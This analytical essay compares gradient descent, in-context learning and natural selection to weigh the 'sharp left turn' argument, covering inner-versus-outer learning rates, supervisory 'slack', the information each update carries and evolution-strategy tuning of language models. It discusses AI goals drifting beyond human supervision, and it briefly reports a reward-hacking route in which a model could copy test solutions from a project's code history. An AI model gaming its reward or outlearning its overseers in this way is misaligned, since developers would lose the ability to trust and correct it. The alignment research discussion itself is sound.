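Much of his case still holds, though. People designed the agents, the environments and the way the agents use their targets. The agents still move towards those targets by gradient descent, so the search produced the targets but didn't change the method of adjusting weights. Training an Atari agent also takes little compute compared with training a large language model, and a search that needed hundreds of full pretraining runs would be far harder to run.

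The experiment also fits awkwardly into the table of mappings. Gradient descent adjusted the meta-network from outside, like evolution, and it also trained the agents, like learning within a lifetime.

For language models, automated searches so far look more like engineering than like natural selection. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes language-model agents that search for better training algorithms. Starting from GRPO, an existing algorithm, they evaluated 64 candidates, some of which substantially improved mathematical reasoning. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), older searches worked within spaces that people had laid out in advance or needed a system that was differentiable from end to end, whereas a language model can propose any idea it can put into words and test it by running code. If such systems took over from engineers, it would still be better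 to compare evolution to engineering, but a product of earlier training would be doing the engineering.

### The case for gradient descent as evolution

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman defends the mapping that Byrnes rejects. He begins with several ways gradient descent looks unlike human learning. Pretraining uses orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. People can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, but training a skill into a network takes a large dataset. Training on one skill can also ruin a network's performance on another, whereas human skills fade slowly.

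Buckman thinks these contrasts come from comparing the wrong things. Evolution was slow too, drew on an immense amount of ancestral experience and could lose old abilities. One reader gave the example of our ancestors losing the ability to breathe underwater after they left the sea. In-context learning is more like human learning, since the model takes in a stream of material and can use it immediately. Buckman also cites the mathematical link between selection and gradient descent.

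The need for huge datasets could mean that training resembles evolution, or that today's learning algorithms are worse than the brain's. Byrnes gives the second explanation. A commenter on his 2021 essay objected that GPT-3 had needed a huge amount of text and that AI would not transform much until it could learn from less. Byrnes answered that researchers were working on more efficient algorithms and would probably find them.

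The contents of the weights are harder to fit into Buckman's mapping. He notes that large language models have more parameters than human DNA could account for, and that a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn. One reader replied that the way engineers build networks inflates the parameter counts, and that the "real" model inside is probably much smaller. But this doesn't explain why a pretrained network can use French. People learn French from parents and teachers rather than inheriting it, so in this respect pretraining corresponds to childhood and school.

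### How both mappings can be partly true

Pretraining also resembles evolution in that it produces a network that can learn from a prompt. Nobody programmed GPT-3 to learn from a few examples. Commenters pressed Byrnes on this after he said that an AGI should be able to read a book and then understand its subject better. One pointed out that GPT-3 could read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it.

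Byrnes agreed that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but he did not think it was the kind of learning an AGI needs. He compared it to seeing a banana hat for the first time. You understand it immediately by combining what you know about bananas and hats, and he thinks you can do this without changing any synapses. He thinks nobody can learn linear algebra that way, because it consists of many new concepts, each building on earlier ones.

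A commenter suggested that a network might learn linear algebra by writing to an external memory, without changing its weights. Byrnes replied that a bicycle mechanic has learned thousands of connected facts about how a loose chain looks, moves and feels to the rider, and the right one comes to mind when needed, whereas a growing pile of notes becomes harder and harder to use. This is a reasonable worry, but it depends on how well a system can organise and search its notes, which can improve.

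The same training run can therefore resemble both a person's learning and natural selection. Gradient descent is like learning when it stores French vocabulary in the weights, and like natural selection when it builds the machinery that lets a network pick up an invented language from a prompt. Another of Byrnes's readers proposed comparing three levels instead of two. Evolution would correspond to engineering, the brain's development over years to training, and the brain's work on a particular problem to running the network.

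With three levels, the outpacing argument depends on how much a network can learn while it runs. If that learning never goes much beyond understanding banana hats, the only fast learner is gradient descent, which developers already watch. But if a running network can work out a new branch of mathematics and keep building on it, gradient descent has produced a second fast learner and is no longer correcting it.

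### Engineers as part of the learner

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, agree with Byrnes that people currently fill evolution's role. They write that the evolutionary scale in machine learning mostly takes the form of ordinary scientific practice, in which research teams publish results and share code.

They also give engineers a job that appears in neither mapping. They divide learning into System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting. A third component, System M, controls when the learner uses each and what it pays attention to. A toddler with a new toy may watch another child play with it, try it out or ask for help, and switches between these without being told to. A language model goes through pretraining and then reinforcement learning because engineers chose that order. On this view, engineers currently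 do the job of System M, so they take the place of part of the child as well as evolution.

Dupoux and colleagues say that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". This is too strong if in-context learning counts as learning, although they mention that users can adapt a model through prompting. Their more important claim is that the model does not choose its own training data or decide when to change its weights.

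They propose to automate the outer loop. A set of parameters, serving as a genome, would specify Systems A, B and M at birth. The agent would then learn throughout a simulated life with System M fixed, and an outer search would adjust the genome based on the agent's score for that whole life. People would write only the scoring function and the environments. This would be much closer to natural selection than anything in a normal training pipeline.

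It would also take a lot of computation, since a whole life gives the outer search only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues estimate that it would take millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points. That is at least a trillion data points, around thirty times the number of steps in the search for Disco57. Byrnes expected programmers to lose patience with such a search, and the proposal depends on simulating lives with far less computation.

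### The story of Ev

Byrnes's 2025 essay, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, tells a story in which a planner designs human beings. The story answers a possible objection that if engineers correspond to evolution, the human case no longer gives any reason to worry about an AI's goals, because engineers can plan and natural selection cannot.

The planner is Ev, a demigod who is intelligent but not omniscient. She works 100,000 years ago and wants people to have high inclusive genetic fitness, which roughly means success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. She gives them a brain that learns throughout life and a set of innate drives, such as pain so that they learn to avoid injury and a liking for sweetness so that they seek sugary food. She tests groups of people in Africa, makes adjustments until they behave much as she intended, and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

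When she returns, people are using contraception, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, drinking Coca-Cola, and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. They still have the drives she gave them, but they have filled the world with things she did not have in mind when she designed those drives. Nobody in her tests had wanted genetic fitness for its own sake. This mattered little until people could invent choices she had not planned for.

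In Byrnes's comparison, Ev stands for the programmers, a human lifetime's learning stands for training, and the 100,000 years stand for a period in which AI systems work things out and act without detailed human approval. The story addresses the weakest parts of the evolution analogy by giving the designer foresight and a chance to test, and by comparing gradient descent to learning within a lifetime. The result still surprises the designer, so the worry about goals does not depend on treating gradient descent as evolution.

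But the story adds no new evidence, because everything that surprises Ev comes from the same human history as before. It also doesn't show that the surprise is bad. Byrnes considers a reply, drawn from Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, that Ev should be fairly pleased because people have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. He answers that Ev is fictional and we can give her whatever goals we like. If our descendants replaced DNA with some other molecule, she might not mind, or she might think it a catastrophe. He claims only that the outcome would surprise her.

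Another objection is that Ev is rather stupid, since she failed to predict many of these developments when she could have. Byrnes hopes that AI programmers will do better, but he expects some of them to be careless about the drives they install. He also thinks the developments look obvious mainly in hindsight.

The objection he takes most seriously is that developers have tools Ev did not use. They can test a system more thoroughly before release, examine its internal workings and supervise it as it runs. He doubts that testing can give high confidence about a system that will go on acquiring new ideas and options. He says he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still has no idea what people will be like in the distant future.

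Supervision is a stronger reply, and Byrnes accepts that it matters. Ev's creations could drift so far because she was away for 100,000 years, whereas a developer can check on an AI system every day. He thinks many optimists assume that people will stay involved at nearly every step, as they do with today's models, and can say what they want whenever something new comes up. He is less reassured, because frequent checks would help much less if an AI system were running a company based on ideas that its supervisors did not understand.

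## How much the inner learner learns between outer updates

In Byrnes's story, Ev leaves people alone for 100,000 years. Natural selection never pauses for that long, since the mix of genes changes slightly every generation, but a person can still learn a great deal before the next change. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimated how much. He thinks people outpaced selection because their brains learned an enormous amount between outer updates, and culture eventually let them pass some of it on. In his view, no sensible AI developer would build a system with such an imbalance between inner learning and outer updates.

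### Pope's count for a human brain

Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 631 million seconds. That gives roughly 1.2 billion inner steps for each outer update.

Pope assumes a rate of two updates per second and calls it conservative. It isn't obvious what one would measure to check this, because synapses all over the brain change at the same time and at very different speeds. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the rate. One update per minute would still give about 10 million inner steps per generation, and ten per second would give more than 6 billion.

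A bigger limitation is that the count treats all updates alike. An hour of staring at a blank wall adds 7,200 steps, the same as an hour of driving lessons. The count measures how many opportunities a brain has to learn before selection acts, but not how much it learns. It also leaves out how much information selection adds in each generation, which matters just as much when comparing the speeds of learning and selection.

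Pope considers a single brain, but selection compares many. A population of 10,000 people takes about 12 trillion steps in one generation. Most of these steps are *parallel*, meaning that they happen in separate learners and don't build on each other. The steps within one brain are *serial*, because what someone learns at 15 can build on what they learned at 5. The longest serial chain is therefore about 1.2 billion steps, however large the population is.

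Some people die before they reach 20, so selection acts during the 20 years, but those deaths only affect which genes reach the next generation. They do not correct what the survivors are learning, and Pope notes that evolution never intervenes when someone learns behaviour that lowers their fitness.

### The same count for language models

If training corresponds to evolution, each gradient step is an outer update. The natural inner step is one token, because every token a network reads or writes changes the activations it uses for the next one. A token is not equivalent to half a second of brain activity, so only very large differences in the number of inner steps per outer update mean much.

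*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models, the larger of which was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, with up to 94.4 million in each gradient step. The developers gradually lengthened the sequences from about 4,000 tokens to a million, so a full batch held about 23,000 of the shortest sequences or 90 of the longest. The network processes each sequence separately, so the inner learner can build on earlier tokens only within a single sequence.

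Pretraining is even less serial than this suggests. The text already exists, so the computer can process every position at once, and each prediction uses at most 61 layers of computation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A conclusion it writes at token 1,000 can go back through all the layers at token 1,001, which allows a much longer chain of reasoning.

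NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on reasoning problems in which each update used 256 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 attempts in total. An attempt could run to 131,072 tokens, so each update used at most 537 million tokens.

| Learner | Inner step | Serial steps per outer update | Learners in parallel | Total steps per outer update |
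|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, by Pope's count | Half a second of life | About 1.2 billion | Everyone in the generation | 1.2 billion for each person |
| Pretraining in *DeepSeek-V4*, short sequences | A token read | About 4,000 | About 23,000 | Up to 94.4 million |
| Pretraining in *DeepSeek-V4*, longest sequences | A token read | About 1 million | About 90 | Up to 94.4 million |
| Reinforcement learning in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | A token written | Up to 131,072 | 4,096 | Up to 537 million |

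The 537 million in the last column is a total across thousands of separate attempts, so it isn't directly comparable to the brain's 1.2 billion, which is for one person. In serial steps, a 20-year generation is about 9,000 times longer than the longest of these reasoning attempts. The difference is probably larger for a typical attempt, because many will finish before the limit of 131,072.

Work with tools can take longer. When NVIDIA trained the same model on agent tasks, in which it takes actions and sees their results, an attempt could last up to two hours. Twenty years is about 88,000 times as long. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training on software problems in which a model could write up to 192,000 tokens across 200 turns before hidden tests checked its solution.

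The context window used to set a firm limit on the length of an attempt, but newer training methods avoid this limit. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the model writes a summary when its context fills up, then continues from it. One score for the finished task trains both the work and the summaries, so the inner learner can learn across several context windows before a single outer update.

In Byrnes's preferred analogy, engineers correspond to evolution, so the inner steps are gradient steps and the outer update is a new version of the training code. Dividing DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens by its largest batch gives about 350,000 gradient steps in one pretraining run, though the true number is somewhat higher because the early batches were smaller. That is still thousands of times fewer than Pope's 1.2 billion. Engineers can also stop a run partway through.

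### After the weights stop changing

A deployed system usually gets no further outer updates, so the number of inner steps it can take has no fixed limit. That number depends on how long people run the system before they shut it down or replace it with a new version.

Developers are also making it more practical for models to work for longer. An earlier DeepSeek model discarded its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, whereas DeepSeek-V4 keeps all of it during tasks that use tools. DeepSeek tested V4 on software tasks with up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens. NVIDIA trained one of its models to discard old search results when they take up too much room, so it can keep searching for longer than its context window would otherwise allow.

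NVIDIA reports that it can serve Nemotron 3.5 Super at 50 tokens per second or more for each user. At 50 tokens per second, one deployed copy working without a break would take about nine months to reach Pope's number of 1.2 billion tokens. That is a long time for a single task, but nothing about the weights would prevent a run that long.

The model had not necessarily learned as much as a 20-year-old by then. A model that throws away old search results also loses whatever it learned from them, unless it wrote that down. Material that stays in the context becomes harder to use as the context grows. On RULER, a test of how well models use long inputs, the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 95.3 with inputs of 64,000 tokens and 76.8 with inputs of a million.

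A popular model may also produce billions of tokens a day across all its users. Separate copies produce these tokens in parallel, like 10,000 people who learn separately and never meet, so the total doesn't make any one copy more experienced.

### Whether a large imbalance is inefficient

Pope does not think developers will recreate the brain's situation. He argues that a given amount of computing power produces a more capable system when developers use it for one large training run than when they divide it among millions of small learners and discard each one. He points to OpenAI's GPT-4, whose developers predicted some aspects of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. He doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4 used as much compute as the final run.

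He also cites research on *meta-learning*, or training a system to learn new tasks quickly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method known as MAML, which has two loops:

1. For each task, the inner loop starts from the same initial weights θ and takes one or a few gradient steps on a handful of examples. With one step, the adapted weights are θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the loss on that task and α is the step size.
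2. The outer loop tests the adapted weights θ′ on new examples from the same task. It then changes the initial weights θ so that the adapted weights will do better next time.

The outer loop therefore optimizes for a good starting point for learning, which may not be a good answer to any particular task. Suppose a network has one weight, and half of its tasks require that weight to be 2 while the other half require 4. The outer loop would set the starting weight to 3, and the inner loop could then move it in either direction.

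MAML worked well, but it was unclear how much the inner loop contributed. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested this by letting the inner loop change only the network's last layer during testing. The task was to sort images into five categories after seeing five labelled examples of each. MAML was right 63.1 percent of the time with the full inner loop and 61.0 percent with the restricted one. The initial weights already produced useful descriptions of images, and the inner loop mostly matched those descriptions to the new categories.

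The researchers then trained a version called ANIL, short for "almost no inner loop", in which only the last layer adapts. It scored 61.5 percent on the same test and did at least as well as MAML on several others, including some in reinforcement learning. Pope takes this as evidence that a large inner loop is wasteful. He writes that MAML used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop, and that the later work performed about as well with almost none of that compute, or even with no inner loop.

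The evidence is weaker than this suggests. ANIL removed almost all of the inner loop but made each training step only 1.7 times faster, which is hard to reconcile with the loop using at least ten times as much compute as the rest. The version with no inner loop was still trained with one. Raghu and colleagues found that training still benefited from treating each task separately, and that ordinary training on many tasks together gave features worse than random ones for this purpose. An inner loop can apparently help produce a good network even if the finished network works almost as well without it.

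The inner loop is also very small. It takes only a few gradient steps on a few images, so we can learn little from it about what a learner could do with 100,000 steps. Researchers in 2019 could remove most of this well-known inner loop with little loss in performance, but that doesn't establish that large inner loops are inefficient in general.

### What long reasoning changes

Reasoning models are a much better test, since developers can reduce the reasoning and measure the effect. *DeepSeek-V4* compares three modes of the same model on a high-school mathematics contest. Without extended reasoning and with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the larger model solved 31.7 percent of the problems. With reasoning and a limit of 128,000 tokens, it solved 94.0 percent. Tripling the limit to 384,000 tokens and training the model to reason for longer raised this only to 95.2 percent, but the same change raised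 its score on a much harder set of problems from 27.4 to 38.3 percent.

Removing this inner loop would clearly make the model much worse at mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the three modes scored 82.9, 87.1 and 87.5 percent, so the inner loop added much less there. This resembles the result for MAML, in which the outer loop had already supplied most of what the task required. But the mathematics scores don't measure how much the model *learned* while reasoning. Some of the improvement surely comes from checking calculations and trying several approaches, which can solve a problem without making the model any better at the next one.

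In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, someone asked a reader who had praised the essay whether very long chains of thought now meet the conditions that Pope had called absurd. Those conditions were that developers create an obvious inner optimizer whose objective does not mention human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer, and let it run unsupervised. The reader replied that training can act on the contents of the reasoning, while natural selection cannot act on what an animal saw, and added that it is unclear whether a lifetime corresponds to one chain of thought or to all the chains in a training run.

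If it corresponds to one chain, the numbers still fall short of Pope's. In a footnote, he advises anyone who suspects they have built an evolution-style inner optimizer to look for a part that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer optimizer does. A reasoning attempt of 131,072 tokens would need to be more than 7,000 times longer to match that ratio, and it changes activations instead of parameters.

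But a learner may not need a billion steps to outpace the process that made it. At Pope's rate of two steps per second, 131,072 steps are about 18 hours of human experience, and 192,000 are about 27 hours. Someone learning to drive can make a lot of progress in that time. Like the driver, a reasoning model starts with a lot of preparation, so a short attempt does not rule out fast learning.

Long reasoning also separates two things that Pope treats together, the number of steps and the amount of compute. By a common rule of thumb, calculating a gradient takes about twice as much compute as running the network forwards, so in pretraining the outer optimizer uses more compute than the inner learner. Reinforcement learning also has to generate the attempts, which makes the inner learner's compute roughly equal to the outer optimizer's. Longer attempts don't change this ratio much, because the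 gradient calculation has to cover the extra tokens too.

Pope was therefore largely right that training would not give the inner learner vastly more compute than the outer optimizer. But the inner learner can still take more than 100,000 steps between outer updates during training, and in deployment it gets nearly all of the compute. Developers accept that imbalance in deployment because users want the answers, whether or not it would be efficient in training.

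### Slack

The number of steps between outer updates is only a rough guide to how freely a learner can develop. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay from September 2025, proposes *slack*, the room an inner learner has to manoeuvre before the outer optimizer corrects it. On this view, Ev's long absence was slack, and so is a human lifetime, since it gives selection little information beyond whether the person had children. The essay suggests that researchers might measure an AI system's slack by counting its unsupervised computations between rewarded actions.

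This gives a different answer from counting steps per update. In pretraining, the network may read a million tokens in a sequence before its weights change, but the loss covers its prediction at every token, so the slack is about one token. In NVIDIA's software training, up to 192,000 tokens could pass before a single pass-or-fail result, so the slack was close to the length of the whole attempt. The company later combined the abilities of several specialised models by having them score every token another model wrote. Those attempts could also reach 192,000 tokens, but the slack was again about one token.

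The software training shows why slack might matter. A program that passes the hidden tests earns the reward even if the model copied the solution. NVIDIA found ways a model could have done this, such as reading later versions of the code in the project's history. The engineers deleted that history and blocked commands that could download it again. They also penalized the specific tokens responsible for badly formed reasoning and tool calls. If an attempt ran out of turns or time, they left it out of the update, so some of the longest attempts received no correction.

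Summaries add a further difficulty. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the effect of any one summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on later summaries, so success or failure at the end is weak evidence of whether that summary was good. It proposes adding a training signal that evaluates each summary directly, which in effect reduces the slack without shortening the task.

Tokens are an imperfect measure of slack because a model might write 100,000 tokens of routine code and learn nothing, or reach an important new idea in 50. The measure also works less well in deployment, where there may be no rewards to count tokens between. People can still read a system's output or stop the system, but these checks don't change its weights. Slack then depends on how often someone checks the output and whether they understand it.

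The essay asks how much slack AI training allows, to make the dispute over the sharp left turn more concrete. A commenter replied that the amount is "not a crux", so settling it would not settle the disagreement. According to the commenter, people on Pope's side would concede if there were a lot of slack, but they don't think there is. The commenter said people on Yudkowsky's and Soares's side would not be reassured if there were only a little, because they also doubt whether humanity can and will do anything with it.

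By this account, the amount of slack still matters to someone who agrees with Pope. Evidence of long, unsupervised learning in deployed systems should worry them, though evidence of close supervision would not reassure Soares. The commenter thought the term could at least help people work out whether they disagree about how much slack there is, what people are willing to do with it, or what they are able to do. NVIDIA's fix for copied solutions is a small example of why ability matters. The fix left the amount of slack unchanged, and the engineers could make it because they already knew which shortcut to look for.

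## How much information each outer update carries

In NVIDIA's software training, 192,000 tokens of work could produce a single pass-or-fail result, and a whole lifetime provides similarly little information to natural selection. So how much an inner learner does between outer updates matters, but so does each update's *bandwidth*, the amount of information it can carry from the environment into the learner.

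Information here means a reduction in uncertainty. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles that number, so 10 bits can pick out one of 1,024. People may have learned faster than natural selection partly because each update from selection carries so few bits. If a gradient step carries far more, a trained network has less room to learn faster than its training process.

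### Why selection gains information slowly

Reproductive success is one number for a whole animal. A finch that starved in a drought may have had too small a beak, but its death counted equally against the genes for its immune system, its wing shape and thousands of other inherited traits. The effect of the beak shows up only in an average over many birds.

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) measures the information a species has gained by how far selection has narrowed the range of its observable traits. If half the animals have blue eyes and half have brown, and later they all have blue, the species has gained one bit. Suppose blue-eyed animals survive 20 percent better and both colours breed true. The ratio of blue to brown then grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, and blue takes about 25 generations to reach 99 percent. The species therefore gains less than 0.04 bits per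 generation, even though the difference in survival is large.

Several writers have proposed upper limits. In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura put the maximum at one bit per generation, according to a summary by the physicist David MacKay that Worden quotes. Kimura defined a generation as the time in which the population doubles. If half of the doubled population then dies, the deaths can rule out at most half of the possibilities, which is one bit of information.

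Worden's limit, first published in 1995, is log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per pair. With four offspring the limit is one bit, and with 16 it is three. All the traits of a species share this total, so he expects the design of the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. He admits that his mathematics is not rigorous. The limit also covers only long-run averages. For example, if moles lost their eyes through one genetic switch, their descendants could quickly regain them by reversing it.

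If a generation lasts 20 years, about 100,000 generations have passed in the last 2 million years. Worden's estimate therefore implies that the human brain has gained at most 100,000 bits of new design in that time, or 12.5 kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of plain text. He concludes that this is very little compared with the design the mammalian brain already had. If he is right, nearly everything that separates a rocket engineer from our ancestors of 2 million years ago comes from learning, although a few kilobytes of new design in the right place could greatly improve how well a brain learns.

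### The dispute about sex

MacKay published a model in 1999 that gives a much higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. It works as follows:

1. A genome is a string of G bits, each of which is either good or bad. An animal's fitness is its number of good bits.
2. In each generation the population doubles, and only the fitter half survives to breed.
3. If the bits start at random, the average animal has G/2 good ones, with a standard deviation of √G/2. The survivors average about 0.8 standard deviations more, so the population gains about 0.4√G good bits.
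4. With sex, each child gets a mixture of its parents' genomes. This restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain about as much again.

For a genome of 100 million bits, that comes to about 4,000 bits per generation. Without sex, the survivors soon become nearly identical, and only new mutations supply variation. MacKay found that such a population gains at most about one bit per generation. Recombination also raised the capacity of genetic algorithms, which are computer programs modelled on selection, to adapt by orders of magnitude, according to slides published by the Computing Community Consortium (CCC, 2019).

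Worden rejects MacKay's model because it adds up the effects of genes as if each worked alone. An enzyme works only if the whole protein folds correctly, and a chain of chemical reactions needs all of its enzymes. He argues that fitness is therefore at least a product of many factors, so one missing part can reduce it to zero.

MacKay's result could largely hold even if fitness is a product of factors rather than a sum, provided the factors are independent and none is zero. Ranking animals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms, and selection in his model depends only on the order. The result is seriously weakened only if the effect of one gene depends heavily on many others.

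Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, compare two extreme cases for a bacterium whose genome starts as a random sequence of 5 million DNA letters. If the letters do not interact, selection eventually produces the best possible genome, changing about 75 percent of the letters. If every letter affects the value of every other, selection stops after only about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change would do harm. Real organisms lie somewhere in between.

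The supply of useful mutations is another limit. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* argues that with random mating and perfect selection, the gain per generation grows with the square root of the number of incoming beneficial mutations. A hundred of them would give a gain on the order of 10 bits. MacKay's thousands of bits would require an enormous supply of useful variation, which is most plausible at the start of his model, when half the genome is bad. For a species that is already well adapted, a few bits per generation seems a more reasonable guess.

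### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to specify, so the whole genome could hold about 750 megabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 450 times as much.

Most of the genome's capacity probably holds no useful information. Peck and Waxman report that at least 7 percent of the sequence is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there usually reduce fitness. Seven percent of their slightly lower total of 700 megabytes is 49 megabytes, about the text of 80 books. But they warn against treating this as the amount of information that selection added. In their case where every letter interacts, any change does harm once selection gets stuck, so all 5 million letters would count as useful even though selection had changed only 17.

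Selection also has to protect what is already in the genome. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* puts the rate of copying errors in mammals at roughly one per 100 million letters. At that rate, the 7 percent of the human genome under purifying selection would gain about two errors each time it was copied. Some of the differences in survival that could have spread improvements go to removing these errors instead. In the same essay, Yudkowsky also accepted the limit of one bit per generation and made no exception for sexual reproduction.

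### What a gradient adds

A gradient gives a direction for every weight at once. In a network with a million weights, a mutation that shifts all of them at random is almost always nearly at right angles to the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The *cosine* of the angle between the two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In n dimensions its typical size is √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.0008 for a million weights.

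Half of these mutations make the network slightly worse. Comparing the mutant with the original shows whether a given mutation is one of them, which provides at most one bit of information. If the slope stays constant, a successful mutation makes 0.0008 times as much progress as a gradient step of the same length. Matching that step would take about 1,250 successful mutations, or 2,500 trials counting failures. Meanwhile, the weights would drift about 35 step lengths in random directions that contribute nothing to progress.

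A larger population doesn't help much if only the winner survives. Picking the best of 1,024 mutants supplies 10 bits, but the winner's cosine is still only about 0.003. Testing 1,024 mutants also takes far more computation than calculating one gradient.

A gradient can contain a million numbers without carrying a million times as much information as a comparison. Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and someone supplies the correct label for one picture. Given the picture and the current weights, only two gradients are possible, one for each label, so the label supplies at most one bit.

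The numbers in a gradient are also closely related. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two lists of 1,000 numbers, one for the inputs and one for the errors, determine the gradient of all million weights for a single training example. On its blog, the AI company Baseten calls such updates low-rank, the mathematical term for a large table built from a few short lists.

The training data gives a better bound. In pretraining, each token supplies at most as many bits as the network's loss on it, so a token the network predicted with near certainty teaches it almost nothing. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the limit at 16 bits per token early in pretraining, enough to pick one token out of 65,536. For most of the run, he puts it at about 3 bits. As a check, he divides the storage in GPT-4's weights by its number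 of training tokens, using rough figures for both, and also gets about 3 bits.

DeepSeek-V4's largest batches held 94.4 million tokens. At 3 bits per token, one gradient step could carry about 280 million bits, or 35 megabytes, which is most of the 49 megabytes in the simple estimate for the human genome. The network surely learns less than this. Some surprises are noise, such as the digits of a stranger's phone number, and a fact that appears 50 times counts only once. But if just one bit in a thousand were useful, the step would still carry about 280,000 bits, far more than even MacKay's model allows per generation.

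### When selection follows the gradient

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) showed that mutation and selection can nevertheless amount to gradient descent on average. The method adds a small random number to every weight and keeps the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β means stricter selection.

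The one-weight network from earlier shows why this works. Its weight is 1 and its error is 16. Suppose a mutation raises or lowers the weight by 0.1 with equal probability, and β is 0.1. Raising the weight cuts the error to 14.44, so the network always keeps that change. Lowering it increases the error to 17.64, and the network keeps that change about 85 percent of the time. On average, the weight therefore rises by about 0.0076 per mutation.

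Whitelam and colleagues proved that for small mutations, the average movement is βσ²/2 times the slope, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. Here the formula gives 0.008. Their simulations showed the same correspondence in shallow and deep networks with small but finite mutations.

The result holds for the average over many independent runs. A single run also moves randomly, and in a large network this random movement can be far greater than the average movement. The proof also covers only one network at a time, without a population or sexual reproduction, and Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated evolutionary methods do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Buckman notes that computing the gradient directly is vastly more efficient. So the two processes can move in the same direction on average but differ enormously in how much information each update carries.

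### Tuning language models by mutation

Given these numbers, mutation looks hopeless for a network with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it anyway. An *evolution strategy* makes N copies of a model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

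θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

Here θ stands for the weights, εₙ is the noise in copy n, Zₙ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α sets the step size. The method never computes a gradient, but it uses the results of all the copies, including the bad ones.

The researchers used seven pretrained models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, and 30 copies per update. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million weights or fewer. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The researchers compared the method with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, and gave each method the same number of attempts at training questions.

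| Model | Accuracy before tuning | PPO | GRPO, 30 attempts per question | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Across all seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for this version of GRPO. In most cases it matched the reinforcement-learning methods with less than 20 percent as many attempts. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution run. However, these results come from one arithmetic puzzle, and the models had already been pretrained with gradient descent.

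Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the method more efficient for models with billions of weights. Their version, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each layer by multiplying two short lists of random numbers, so a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 8,000 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. They found that this saved a lot of memory and computation with a negligible loss of performance.

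Restricting the noise this way does little harm, even though any one trial can reach only a tiny fraction of the possible changes to a layer. Under a simplified model in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026), the restriction adds only 0.098 percent to the random variation in the update at a width of 4,096, and the increase shrinks as layers get wider. The paper also introduces a variant that evaluates one copy for each random direction instead of two. In 14 tests on models with up to 14 billion weights, the variant did better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none.

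### Why 30 copies can be enough

According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), researchers had long assumed that evolution strategies needed populations in the thousands. This assumption was understandable, because with 30 copies and 8 billion weights, the combined update would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.00006 with the true gradient.

Qiu and colleagues tentatively suggest that language models have a low *intrinsic dimension*, meaning that tuning them requires movement in relatively few directions. Random movement in the other directions would then make little difference to the score. If only 200 directions mattered, for example, the update from 30 copies would have a cosine of about 0.36 with the gradient within those directions. The low dimension would be a result of pretraining, which has already arranged the weights so that small changes can produce useful new behaviour.

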